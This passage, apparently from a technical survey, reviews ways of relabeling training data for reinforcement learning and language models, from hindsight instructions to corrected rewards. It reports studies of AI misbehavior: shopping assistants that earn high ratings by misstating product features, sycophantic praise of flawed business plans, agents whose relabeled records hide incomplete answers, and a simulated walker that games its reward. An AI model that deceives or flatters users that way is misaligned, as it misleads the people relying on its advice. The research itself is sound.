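When the method fails, it barely changes the policy. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the logged behavior picks them equally often. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always picking the better action. Russo also proves that the relative improvement approximately equals the change in the policy, measured by χ² divergence. An engineer can therefore estimate the gain by comparing the old and new policies, without collecting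 new attempts.

The guarantee covers only the success criterion used for the tags. If engineers count a run as a success when its return passes a threshold, a moderately high threshold can speed up learning, but a very high one favors volatile actions with poor average returns.

Language models seem to suit this method in one respect, because adding a word to a text has no random result. Rejection sampling is one form of the method. But the outcome of advice depends on more than the text. Sound bakery plans probably earned both praise and good sales, so a model could learn to associate praise with the tag "The business succeeded." Given the same tag and the plan that loses $6 per box, it might then praise that plan, treating the tag as a fact about the plan when the user meant it as a request for better advice.

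### Feedback as a tag for language models

*Quark* (2022) uses reward tags to remove toxic or negative writing from the output of GPT-2-style models. It adds a new token to the model's vocabulary for each level of reward and puts the matching token before the prompt. The method repeatedly generates text, sorts it by reward and trains on the tagged results, so it relies on newly generated text as well as on labels.

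In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) trained a language model on stored preference pairs. They put both answers into one training text, with "Bad" before the losing answer and "Good" before the winning one, or with a longer phrase such as "a worse summary." The model learns to predict the answers but not the feedback. Paired answers are often similar, so the model could do well by copying the first answer when predicting the second. To discourage this, the researchers randomly hid up to 5% of the preceding tokens. After training, the prompt ends with "Good" so that the model writes the kind of answer people preferred.

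The Chain of Hindsight paper fine-tuned existing models, including one with 6 billion parameters, and asked 75 people to compare the results. For summaries, the raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to reinforcement learning from human feedback in 45% of comparisons and the reverse in 31%, with the rest tied. Chain of Hindsight also beat a model trained on single tagged answers, by 42% to 30%, which suggests that training on two answers side by side helps beyond the effect of the tags. Replacing the bare labels with descriptive phrases made little difference, with 74% of comparisons tied. On small models, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

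Large-scale training still uses this principle, mostly without explicit tags. Russo considers fine-tuning on a model's own high-scoring answers a core part of current pipelines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* goes further, interpreting both reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO as forms of conditioning on preferred outcomes, with a learned preference in place of the return.

### Good and bad text in pretraining

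Tags can also be added much earlier, while a language model is still learning from raw text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic classifier to score every sentence of the training data for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on its score. They trained the model on all of the text and prompted it with the "good" marker when generating. They ran similar experiments on personal information, such as email addresses, and on badly formatted Python code.

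Tagging is meant to let a model learn from bad text without imitating it. An abusive forum post may still contain facts, grammar and arguments, which a filter would remove along with the abuse. With tags, the model can learn all of these while the habit of abuse stays tied to the "bad" tag.

The results mostly fit this account. The average toxicity score of generated text fell from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011 with tags. The tagged model also matched the standard one on language-understanding tests and slightly beat it at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering reduced bad output about as well, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model furthest from GPT-3, and the researchers used that distance as a rough measure of lost ability. The exception was programming, where the tagged model fell behind the standard one on a benchmark of coding problems and only filtering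 closed the gap.

Tagging from the start of training also helped. For personal information, the model trained this way had a leakage score of 0.0013, while the best models that received feedback only in the second half of training scored 0.0018.

These models had only 124 million parameters. The classifier that tagged the training data also graded the output, so the grading would miss any bad output the classifier couldn't recognize. When another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would provoke bad output, the tagged models held up better than the standard ones, but their scores kept getting worse, with no sign of leveling off.

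Later work supports parts of the claim in larger models. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tags each text with the web address it came from, so tags don't have to be judgments. Asking for text from Wikipedia made the output less toxic even in a model trained without these tags, and the effect was stronger in the model trained with them.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of the claim, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. It measured how often harmful requests succeeded after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to wear away safety training. Harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time when the pretraining data was unfiltered and 43.8% of the time when only the safest text was kept. This result is evidence against simply removing bad text. Maini and colleagues attribute the increase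 to the model never having seen the patterns it needed to handle.

Most of the improvement, however, came from rewriting. Adding versions of the unsafe text that put it in context lowered the rate to 33.6%. Examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and essays on why the content was harmful brought it to 20.0%. The researchers then added tags by scattering a warning token through the unsafe passages. During generation, they discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to be followed by that token. The full recipe lowered the rate to 8.4%.

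Maini and colleagues also report a rate of about 30% for a model that was given the tags only in fine-tuning, and conclude that tags must come early. But that model had standard pretraining, which lacked both the early tags and the rewritten text. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% is better evidence for tagging, although it combines the effects of the tags and the special generation method. Neither comparison tests the original claim, which concerned the effect of tags alone on a model trained on bad text in its original form. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also favors starting early, either at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

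A model trained on tagged data still learns to produce the bad text, and anyone who can insert the "bad" marker can ask for it. Inoculation prompting also ties unwanted behavior to a prompt that is absent in normal use. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) tries to avoid teaching the model to produce such text, without using tags. The model still reads toxic passages, but training either ignores its predictions of the toxic words or penalizes it for predicting them. The model can use those words to predict the harmless text that follows, but it is never trained to produce them.

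## Rewriting instructions for language models and agents

An ordinary instruction can serve the same purpose as a "good" or "bad" marker. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe what they believe was the first use of hindsight relabeling on language models. They treat the instruction as a goal, as in hindsight experience replay, and replace it when the model's answer does not meet it.

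Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) alternates between two phases. In the first, the model answers reasoning questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem." In the second, a script checks each answer against the known solution. Correct answers keep their instruction, while wrong ones get "Generate a wrong answer to this problem." The model then trains on all of these pairs by supervised learning. An extra loss term makes each answer more likely under its own question and instruction than under the other question-instruction pairs in the batch, which discourages the model from ignoring the instruction.

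On 12 reasoning tasks, a FLAN-T5-large model trained with HIR averaged about 68% correct. Fine-tuning on the reference answers averaged 64%, fine-tuning on only the model's correct answers averaged 56%, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm averaged 35%. On a puzzle about tracking five shuffled objects, HIR reached 61%, while fine-tuning on the model's correct answers stayed at 16%, the same as the untrained model.

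The relabeled failures in HIR are useful only for their contrast with the correct answers, because nobody needs a model that gives wrong answers on request. An agent's failed run, however, often contains useful work that a more specific instruction can describe.

### Writing a request to fit the run

*AgentHER* relabels the failed runs of agents that browse websites or call online tools. Suppose an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the user's price cap. The run is a failure, but it would have satisfied a user with no cap. The method processes stored runs in four stages:

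1. A detector classifies the failure and gives the run a weight between 0 and 1. It discards crashes with no useful output and runs with serious errors, such as made-up observations.
2. A language model lists what the agent achieved, using only facts that appear in the run.
3. GPT-4o mini writes the new request, and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different developer, checks it against the run. Both must report a confidence of at least 0.5, and the writer gets up to three tries.
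4. The pipeline stores the run under its new request, as material for supervised fine-tuning and for DPO.

If no attempt in the third stage satisfies both models, the pipeline can still keep a request that only the writer approved, with a confidence as low as 0.4.

The preference pairs are also unusual because each contains one run under two requests, with the new request preferred, instead of two answers to one prompt. DPO then makes the run more likely under the new request relative to the original one. Training without these pairs lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

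The main experiment used WebArena, a set of simulated websites. GPT-3.5 Turbo, chosen because it is weak, produced 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones. The pipeline accepted 71.5% of the failures and cost $2.98 to run. The table shows success rates on 200 separate test tasks for two of the four models trained on the results. Agent Workflow Memory, the strongest competing method, extracts reusable routines from successful runs.

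| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% | 18.0% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% | 22.3% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 22.4% | 25.6% |
| Successful runs and relabeled failures | 26.5% | 29.9% |

Accurate labels explain only part of the gain. When the new requests were random, the Qwen model still reached 20.4%, better than with successful runs alone. Requests that fit the runs added another 6.1 points.

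Repeating the process for two more rounds, with failures collected from the improved Qwen model, raised its success rate only from 26.5% to 28.2%. The share of failures that the pipeline could relabel fell to 66%, because a better agent fails on harder tasks.

### Finding every goal in a run

In *Spinning Straw into Gold*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) also relabel successful runs, since an agent may complete other tasks on the way to the one it was given. They call their method Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL) and test it mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In one run, the agent has to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It puts a mug in the fridge instead, which correctly demonstrates "put a mug in the fridge."

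In HSL, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, attempts tasks throughout training. A larger one, Llama-3.3-70B, lists every goal achieved in each run. For each goal, HSL cuts the run off at the step that achieved it, and the larger model marks every earlier action as relevant or irrelevant. HSL keeps the irrelevant actions in the small model's input but excludes its predictions of them from the loss, so the small model doesn't learn to repeat them.

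HSL also changes how often each record appears in training. It draws records with a probability proportional to

w = (n/T)^0.8 × n,

where n is the number of relevant actions and T is the total number. A run with 8 relevant actions out of 10 gets a weight of 6.7. If the same 8 are spread over 30 actions, the weight drops to 2.8. A perfect three-step solution to an easy task gets a weight of 3. The formula therefore favors long tasks that the agent completed efficiently.

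With 800 human-supplied demonstrations, HSL solved 83.6% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 55.2% with the same 800 and 78.4% with the full set of more than 3,200. Adding DPO to HSL raised the result with 800 demonstrations to 92.5%. Gains were much smaller on WebShop, a simulated online store, where the average score rose from 63.8 to 67.0 out of 100. Each WebShop run ends with one purchase, so it can achieve only one goal.

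Recognizing that a chore is finished is much easier than finishing it. When the larger model acted as the agent, it solved only 20.9% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms, so it wasn't simply passing on its own skill.

Without masking, HSL with 800 demonstrations fell to 58.2%, barely above ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to weak agents that wander back and forth, for example by opening the same cupboard repeatedly. They also tried relabeling only failed runs, and only with the final goal achieved, as earlier hindsight methods often do. With the full set of demonstrations, this version reached 70.2%, worse than no relabeling.

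### Relabeling while a robot trains

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* uses relabeling inside reinforcement learning. It builds on GRPO, an algorithm that has a robot attempt an instruction several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight attempts in a group fail, they score the same, so the robot learns nothing from them.

Unless most of the eight attempts in a group succeeded, the new method picks one of the failures and gives its video to a vision-language model, which writes an instruction describing what the robot did. The same model then judges all eight attempts against that instruction. Some succeed and some fail, which makes the group useful for training. The robot learns from these results and from the original instruction at the same time.

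The researchers constrain the vision-language model in three ways. They give it a list of the objects in the scene, let it answer "Nothing" if the gripper touched no object, and let it answer "unsure" when judging an attempt, which earns half a point. Removing any one of these constraints reduced the gains.

On simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, the method needed about 6 training steps to match what plain GRPO reached after about 30, so it used roughly a fifth as many attempts. When a physical robot arm was trained to put a green container in a bowl, its success rate rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. The researchers trained the physical robot only once with each method, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

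The robot chose its actions under the old instruction, so training on the new one has to correct for the difference. An exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new and old instructions, then multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. Over a long run, the product shrinks to a median of about two in a trillion. The researchers use only the current step's ratio, which has a median of 0.94. This introduces some bias, but the exact correction did worse than not relabeling at all.

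Accurate labels mattered more here than in *AgentHER*. On a task to close a microwave, success rose from 0% to 94% with the right instructions, but stayed at 0% when the researchers shuffled the new instructions among the groups. How the robot learned from the labels also mattered. After 20 steps on one set of tasks, a version of HIR adapted to robots, which imitates the relabeled runs, reached 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for GRPO alone and 29.1% for the new method.

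### How often the new labels are wrong

The two language-agent papers had people check samples of the new labels:

| Labels checked | Share judged correct |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ALFWorld | 90% |
| *AgentHER*, WebArena, no confidence threshold | 85% |
| *AgentHER*, WebArena, one model | 94.1% |
| *AgentHER*, WebArena, two models | 97.1% |
| *AgentHER*, ToolBench (online tools), two models | 96.0% |
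| *AgentHER*, WebArena, rejected requests | 38.7% |

The benefit of the second model is uncertain. The error rates of 5.9% and 2.9% correspond to about 10 bad labels out of 169 and 4 out of 137, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The last row shows that the filter also throws away many good labels.

Some relabeling errors credit an agent with something it didn't do. In ALFWorld, an agent cooled a tomato and stopped, but the new label described it as having put a cool tomato in the fridge. An episode in which a robot was supposed to put a wine bottle in a bowl was relabeled with the instruction "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl."

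Other errors are harder to notice, and one appears in an example that *AgentHER* presents as a success. A user wants a list of open issues on a software project that have gone 30 days without an update. The agent finds 11 open issues and filters for recently updated ones, which leaves 8. It reports "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found." The three issues it filtered out appear to be the ones the user wanted.

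The new request asks for all of the user's open issues, with labels and dates. Both models accepted it with high confidence because the agent had retrieved 11 issues, but the agent's final answer counts only eight. The relabeled record therefore treats an incomplete answer as a perfect response. A verifier that looks for evidence anywhere in a run can miss what the agent told the user.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* uses a stricter test, in which the agent must attempt the rewritten task. Only about half of the originally failed runs led to a success. The other new labels may still be correct, since an agent can do something once by accident and then fail to do it on purpose. A valid demonstration is therefore weak evidence of a reliable skill.

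A third approach keeps doubtful labels but gives them less weight. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) train agents to follow walking directions through simulated buildings. When an agent strays from the route, a vision-language model writes new directions for the path it took. Another model scores how well the directions match the agent's camera images. Human-written directions averaged 0.492 and generated ones 0.307, although the human ones described expert routes rather than an agent's wandering. The score also depends on the scenery. One path scored 0.22 because it passed few distinctive landmarks.

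Weighting each record by a version of this score raised the success rate to 62.6%, compared with 58.6% when every record had full weight and 57.2% without relabeling. A fixed weight of 0.1 gave 59.1%. The scores average about 0.3, but Kim and colleagues did not report a result for a fixed weight of that size. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better overall weight rather than from telling good labels from bad ones.

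### Accurate requests that teach the wrong lesson

An agent's run, unlike the final position of a box, satisfies many possible requests, so whoever writes the new request has to choose among them. The easiest way to write one that fits a failed run is to leave out whatever the agent failed to do.

In another example from *AgentHER*, a user wants a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that has a vegan menu and opens after 9 pm on Sundays. No Italian restaurant in the city has a star. The new request asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, and the verification notes that the missing conditions are "satisfied vacuously." The relabeled record is a reasonable demonstration of restaurant search, but it leaves out the original request, which the agent should have told the user was impossible. Violated conditions like these accounted for 31% of the failures on WebArena.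 Training on the relabeled runs still improved results on ordinary tasks, but overall success rates don't show whether the agent became worse at admitting that a request can't be met.

New requests also skew toward whatever agents achieve by accident. In the ALFWorld data, the most common new goal was to put one object somewhere, which appeared about twice as often as putting two objects in the same place, although the original demonstrations had similar numbers of each. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the new labels. After training with 800 demonstrations, the agent solved every task that involved placing one object but only 55% of the lamp tasks, even though HSL gives extra weight to longer solutions.

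*AgentHER* reports the opposite pattern. Its new requests covered 14 of 18 task types, while the original successes covered 11. But there were 2,144 new requests and only 500 successes, and a larger sample would tend to cover more types anyway.

A request can also be accurate even though no user would make it. HIR's request for a wrong answer is an extreme case. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the relabeling model a fixed list of goal templates, which an open-ended assistant wouldn't have. Kim and colleagues showed the model one human-written set of directions, which made its wording more natural and improved navigation. The people who checked *AgentHER*'s labels judged only whether the run satisfied the request, so the 97.1% is little evidence that the requests were realistic.

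### Learning to obey "Praise this plan"

Like the request to be cheered up, the instruction "Praise this plan" would probably pass a verifier if a pipeline attached it to the bakery record. A model trained on that record would then learn to praise a plan when a user asks for praise, but not how to answer "What do you think of my plan?"

Training on the first request could still change answers to the second. The robot experiments rely on this kind of spillover, since practice at putting a mug in the microwave seems to have helped the robot learn to close it. In an assistant, the same spillover could carry praise over to users who want an honest opinion. The effect could also go the other way if the model learns that praise belongs with requests for praise. The preference pairs in *AgentHER* encourage this, because they would make the praise less likely under the neutral question relative to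 the new request. (Some researchers change prompts deliberately to get this effect.)

We can't predict from the label alone which effect will be stronger, so someone has to measure how the model responds to the original request. The robot researchers did this for the microwave task and found that, by the end of training, the robot never went for the mug when told to close the microwave. But the robot was also trained on the original instruction, and going for the mug earned no reward under that instruction. An assistant trained only on relabeled conversations wouldn't get that correction.

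In the bakery case, an engineer could fine-tune one copy of the assistant on praise relabeled with requests for praise, a second without those records, and a third on the same praise with the original neutral questions. The engineer would then ask each copy for an opinion on new plans with visible flaws and count how often it points them out. If the first copy does so less often than the second, the praise has spilled over. Comparing the first and third copies shows how much worse the spillover would have been without the new instruction.

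Screening the new requests would help, but it can't replace this test. Li and colleagues warn that goals an agent achieves by accident may be of little value to users or even malicious, while current benchmarks treat all goals as equally valuable and safe. They suggest filtering out malicious goals and scoring the rest against the user's original instruction. A safety filter would probably let "Praise this plan" through. Comparing it with the original question is more likely to catch it, because the user asked for an opinion.

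## Reassigning rewards in a fixed dataset

Engineers can also keep the request and replace only the score, or add a score if the record never had one. They might replace a score because the model that produced it has improved or because they now know how the behavior turned out.

### When the reward model improves

Some robots learn from a reward model while that model is still learning from people's comparisons of short clips of the robot's behavior. Each batch of comparisons changes the reward model, but older records of the robot's steps keep their scores from earlier versions. If an old version scored a step at 0.9 and the current one scores the same step at 0.2, a learner that trains on both scores will settle somewhere between them.

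Training only on fresh behavior avoids the problem but wastes most of the robot's experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead rescores every stored step whenever the reward model changes. The robot first explores without feedback, so that the first clips show varied behavior. Training then alternates between collecting comparisons, updating the reward model, rescoring all the stored steps and improving the policy.

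In most tests, an automated teacher chose whichever clip had the higher true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, simulated robots walked and ran as well as robots trained directly on the true reward. On a four-legged walking task, rescoring produced much of the gain. The researchers also acted as teachers. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward had earned top scores by walking on one leg, and they taught it to use both with 200 comparisons.

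Rescoring makes the labels consistent with one another, but they are only as good as the newest reward model. In *PEBBLE*, the robot keeps acting, so people can see new mistakes and correct the reward model, but a learner with a fixed dataset gets no such correction.

### Rating advice after its consequences

People's judgments can also be wrong when they first give them. The shopping assistants trained by Liang and colleagues earned high ratings by inflating customers' expectations. Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026. It collects feedback in four steps:

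1. A simulated customer who needs a particular feature consults the assistants of two stores, each with three versions of a product.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the purchase has the required feature.
4. The customer judges which store gave the better service.

The ordinary method skips the third step. Both methods turn the judgments into preference pairs for DPO or for a reward model. The researchers used 10,000 pairs to train assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model played the customers and simulated the outcomes.

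In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D movies. Two of the three sets could, at $1,807 and $1,475. The third cost $953, and the store's information didn't specify whether it could. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that all three could play 3D movies, and the customer bought the $953 set. The assistant trained with hindsight explained that the $953 set's 3D capability was unspecified and recommended the one at $1,475.

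After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, the smaller assistant had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71, worse than the 0 they would have got by buying nothing. Using hindsight feedback instead raised utility to 0.18. With DPO, the same change raised utility from −0.51 to 0.18.

In the human study, 200 people each shopped in one of ten scenarios, half of them with each version of the larger assistant. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return it. (People who bought nothing received no new information before the second rating.)

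| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that on-the-spot ratings are a poor training signal because they barely distinguish an assistant that misleads people from one that doesn't. The researchers assigned the requirements and generated the assistants' replies in advance, so the study tests honesty about product facts more than skill at open-ended advice. However, there is some sign that the honesty extends beyond shopping. On a set of unrelated hallucination tests, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

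### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches an ideal judgment as the customer sees further ahead. If customers see N steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount on later rewards and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the bound falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 0.05 with 50 steps. But this bound covers only the consequences that the customer doesn't get to see. It assumes that the ones on display are accurate.

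An inaccurate simulator can still help if its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, because the assistant then gains nothing by lying. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. Under reinforcement learning, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

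This is encouraging, but checking whether a television has a feature is much easier than predicting a year of trade at a bakery. Hiding the conversation from the simulator removes the reward for persuasion, but the simulator can still be biased. If it predicts that every bakery will fail, the assistant can score well by talking every baker out of opening.

An accurate outcome can still omit information the customer needs to rate the assistant fairly. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight claimed that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. The purchase had a utility of 0.81 (770/950), but it met the requirement and the customer never learned about the cheaper model, so the customer had no reason to mark the assistant down.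 The researchers also tested a version in which customers see full information about every option, which a real shop could rarely provide.

### Filling in missing rewards with zero

Often nobody has scored the behavior. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine a robot learning to cut an onion. The lab has a few scored attempts and many unscored recordings of the robot picking up onions or cutting carrots. One option is to estimate the missing rewards from the scored attempts, as in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Yu and colleagues tried a cruder method, giving every unscored step a reward of zero, the lowest the task allows.

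Many of the zeros assigned to unscored records are wrong. If a fraction f of a step's records have real scores, filling in zeros for the rest makes a reward of r look like f × r on average. If f is 10% for every step, all rewards shrink tenfold and the best policy stays the same. But the best policy can change when the scores are concentrated in certain situations. Suppose one action has a reward of 0.5 and all of its records have scores, while another has a reward of 1 but only 10% of its records have scores. The second action's reward now appears to be 0.1, so the learner picks the first.

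In the performance guarantee that Yu and colleagues prove, this error costs

Σ [d_data(s, a) − d_π(s, a)] × (1 − f(s, a)) × r(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The sum runs over all situations s and actions a. The two d terms measure how often each combination occurs in the data and under the learned policy π. The harm from the zeros is large when the data contains many rewarding steps that the policy has learned to avoid. But the extra records also reduce errors from having too little data. Those errors can grow with the square of the task's effective length, 1/(1 − γ), while the harm from the zeros grows only in proportion to it. Assigning zeros is therefore most likely to help in long tasks with plenty of unscored data.

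The researchers tested this on a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward, using 10,000 scored steps and about a million unscored ones. A score of 100 matches an expert policy.

| Scored data | Unscored data | Scored data only | Adding zeros | Adding true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Mediocre | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Mediocre | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
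| Mediocre | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

The zero rewards seriously lowered the score only in the third row. Keeping only the unscored steps whose estimated value compared well with the scored data raised that score to 33.2. In the second row, the score fell by the same amount with true rewards, so the zeros didn't cause that drop.

Zeros also did better than a learned reward model in two simulated mazes, scoring 82.7 and 33.1 while the reward model scored 0 in both. Yu and colleagues suggest that zeros can only underestimate the reward, while a reward model sometimes overestimates it and training then steers the policy toward those errors. The learned reward model did better when a robot arm had to close a door, succeeding 99% of the time, compared with 12% for zeros.

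When the researchers checked one of their datasets, about 60% of the unscored data had succeeded at the task, so many of its zeros were wrong. In the last row of the table, a robot learned to hop almost like an expert from expert behavior labeled as worthless, a result that correct labels can't explain.

### Reaching the key with the wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further by corrupting the reward on every record. They trained some learners with zeros, some with random numbers between 0 and 1, and some with the true reward multiplied by −1. Many still behaved well.

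Their smallest example is a five-by-five grid. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The reward is +1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for any other step. The dataset contains 500 runs, of which 100 take the best route to the key and 400 make the same mistake and touch lava. Touching lava ends a run, while the successful runs stay at the key until the 20 steps are up.

A learner that copies the most common action walks into the lava, while a pessimistic offline learner reaches the key by the best route whether it is trained on true, zero, random or negated rewards.

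Pessimism here means assuming the worst about anything the data doesn't show. The lava runs stop early, so the dataset doesn't show what happens next, and the learner assigns it the lowest possible value. Suppose that value is −10. With negated rewards, the reward is +1 for lava and −1 for the key. The lava route then totals about −9 and the key route about −1, so the learner heads for the key. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

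The reward field was wrong, but the length of the runs still indicated success. When people collecting data stop runs that go wrong, the shorter length labels those runs as failures, even without a reward.

### Coverage and positive bias

Two conditions on the dataset make this possible. The first is a formal version of coverage. Let d*(s, a) be the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset made up of that combination. Single-policy concentrability requires

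sup d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) < ∞,

where sup denotes the largest value over all states and actions. If the best policy spends 5% of its time on a step that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio for that step is 5. If the step is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and the condition fails. The condition concerns only the best policy, so the data can leave out everything that policy would never do. In the grid, the 100 successful runs are enough.

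Coverage alone can't rescue a bad reward, because the data may also contain bad behavior that the wrong reward favors. The second condition, positive data bias, rules this out. Take any policy π that comes close to maximizing the wrong reward while staying within the data. The data has a strong positive bias if, for every wrong reward under consideration,

V(π*) − V(π) ≤ ε

for some small ε, where V is the average true return and π* is the best policy. In other words, every policy that the wrong rewards might select is nearly as good as the best one. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data then does nearly as well as possible under any of those rewards.

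If the best policy produced all the data, this holds for any reward, because the only way to stay within the data is to follow that policy. That helps explain how the hopping robot could learn from expert data when the reward was zero. But the data doesn't have to come from experts, since most runs in the grid ended in lava.

### Robots trained on wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. The table shows some results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, on the same scale as before.

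| Robot and source of data | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Two-legged walker, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Cheetah, mediocre and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

A hopper's run ends when it falls, so the longer runs in the first dataset are also the better ones. Data from many policies contains more ways to stay upright, some of them poor. This variety raised the score with true rewards and lowered it with wrong ones. The cheetah's runs all last 1,000 steps however well it moves, so their length doesn't show how good they are, and with wrong rewards it scored well below a policy that copied the data.

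The choice of algorithm matters too. On data from a mediocre walker, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true rewards and 2.0 when every reward was replaced with zero. Decision Transformer, the return-tagging model, was mostly insensitive to the reward.

These experiments still used the true reward to tune the four algorithms with an adjustable degree of pessimism. For each dataset and reward, the researchers tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score. When they used wrong rewards, they also removed the final steps in which hoppers and walkers fell, so that falling would lie outside the data. ATAC's results with true rewards were mostly similar with and without those steps, but removing them still relied on a human judgment about which behavior is bad.

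Li and colleagues took data from 16 simulated safety tasks, deleted every step that broke a safety rule, and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The results were broadly comparable to those of specialized safety algorithms. But on tasks that involved driving in circles, the agents exceeded the safety limit by factors of about two to six.

### When correct rewards are not enough

The same tendency to stay close to the data can lead to poor performance even when the rewards are correct. When Li and colleagues gave the five algorithms true rewards but data from a walker moving at random, none scored above 7.2. In the hopping experiments by Yu and colleagues, adding a million mediocre steps to expert data lowered the score from 77.1 to 64.6, even though every added reward was correct.

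Suppose a dataset of business advice contains only praise, and someone correctly lowers the score of every answer that praised a bad plan. A pessimistic learner would keep praising bad plans, because it assumes that any answer outside the data would be worse. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can pick up gender and racial biases from its data, and that relabeling with a different reward can't easily correct them. They didn't test this experimentally, but it follows from the same mechanism.

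### What carries over to language models

Liang and colleagues tested hindsight ratings on language models, so their result applies directly to chatbots, at least for advice with checkable facts. The wrong-reward experiments covered only simulated control tasks, and there are reasons to doubt that training a chatbot would work as well despite wrong rewards.

Standard language-model training includes a penalty that resembles pessimism, but it keeps the model close to its starting point rather than to the dataset. If the starting model flatters users, the penalty helps preserve the flattery. Wrong labels also have different effects. Negating the rewards would flip every preference pair, so DPO would train toward the worse answers. GRPO learns nothing if all rewards are zero. Conversations may also lack a helpful length bias, since a chat can end early when the user gets a good answer or when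 they give up.

The warning about biased data seems more likely to carry over. A model tuned to stay close to flattering behavior will be hard to change with better scores alone, regardless of how the tuning keeps it close.

Li and colleagues recommend training offline learners on wrong rewards as well as true ones, to measure how much of the performance comes from the data. This suggestion applies to any study of relabeling, and the random requests in *AgentHER* served the same purpose.

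## Correcting and flipping preference labels

A preference label, unlike a rating, is either right or backwards, so fixing a wrong one only takes swapping the winner and loser. The hard part is knowing which labels to swap. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that wrong labels are pervasive in public preference datasets, whatever the source of the labels.

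### What random flips do

The formula that turns a difference in scores into a chance of winning, σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), is called the Bradley-Terry model. Solving it for the scores gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the chance that y₁ wins. If careful annotators would pick y₁ 90% of the time, the reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Now suppose that random slips reverse a share e of the labels. In the dataset, y₁ then wins with probability

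(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

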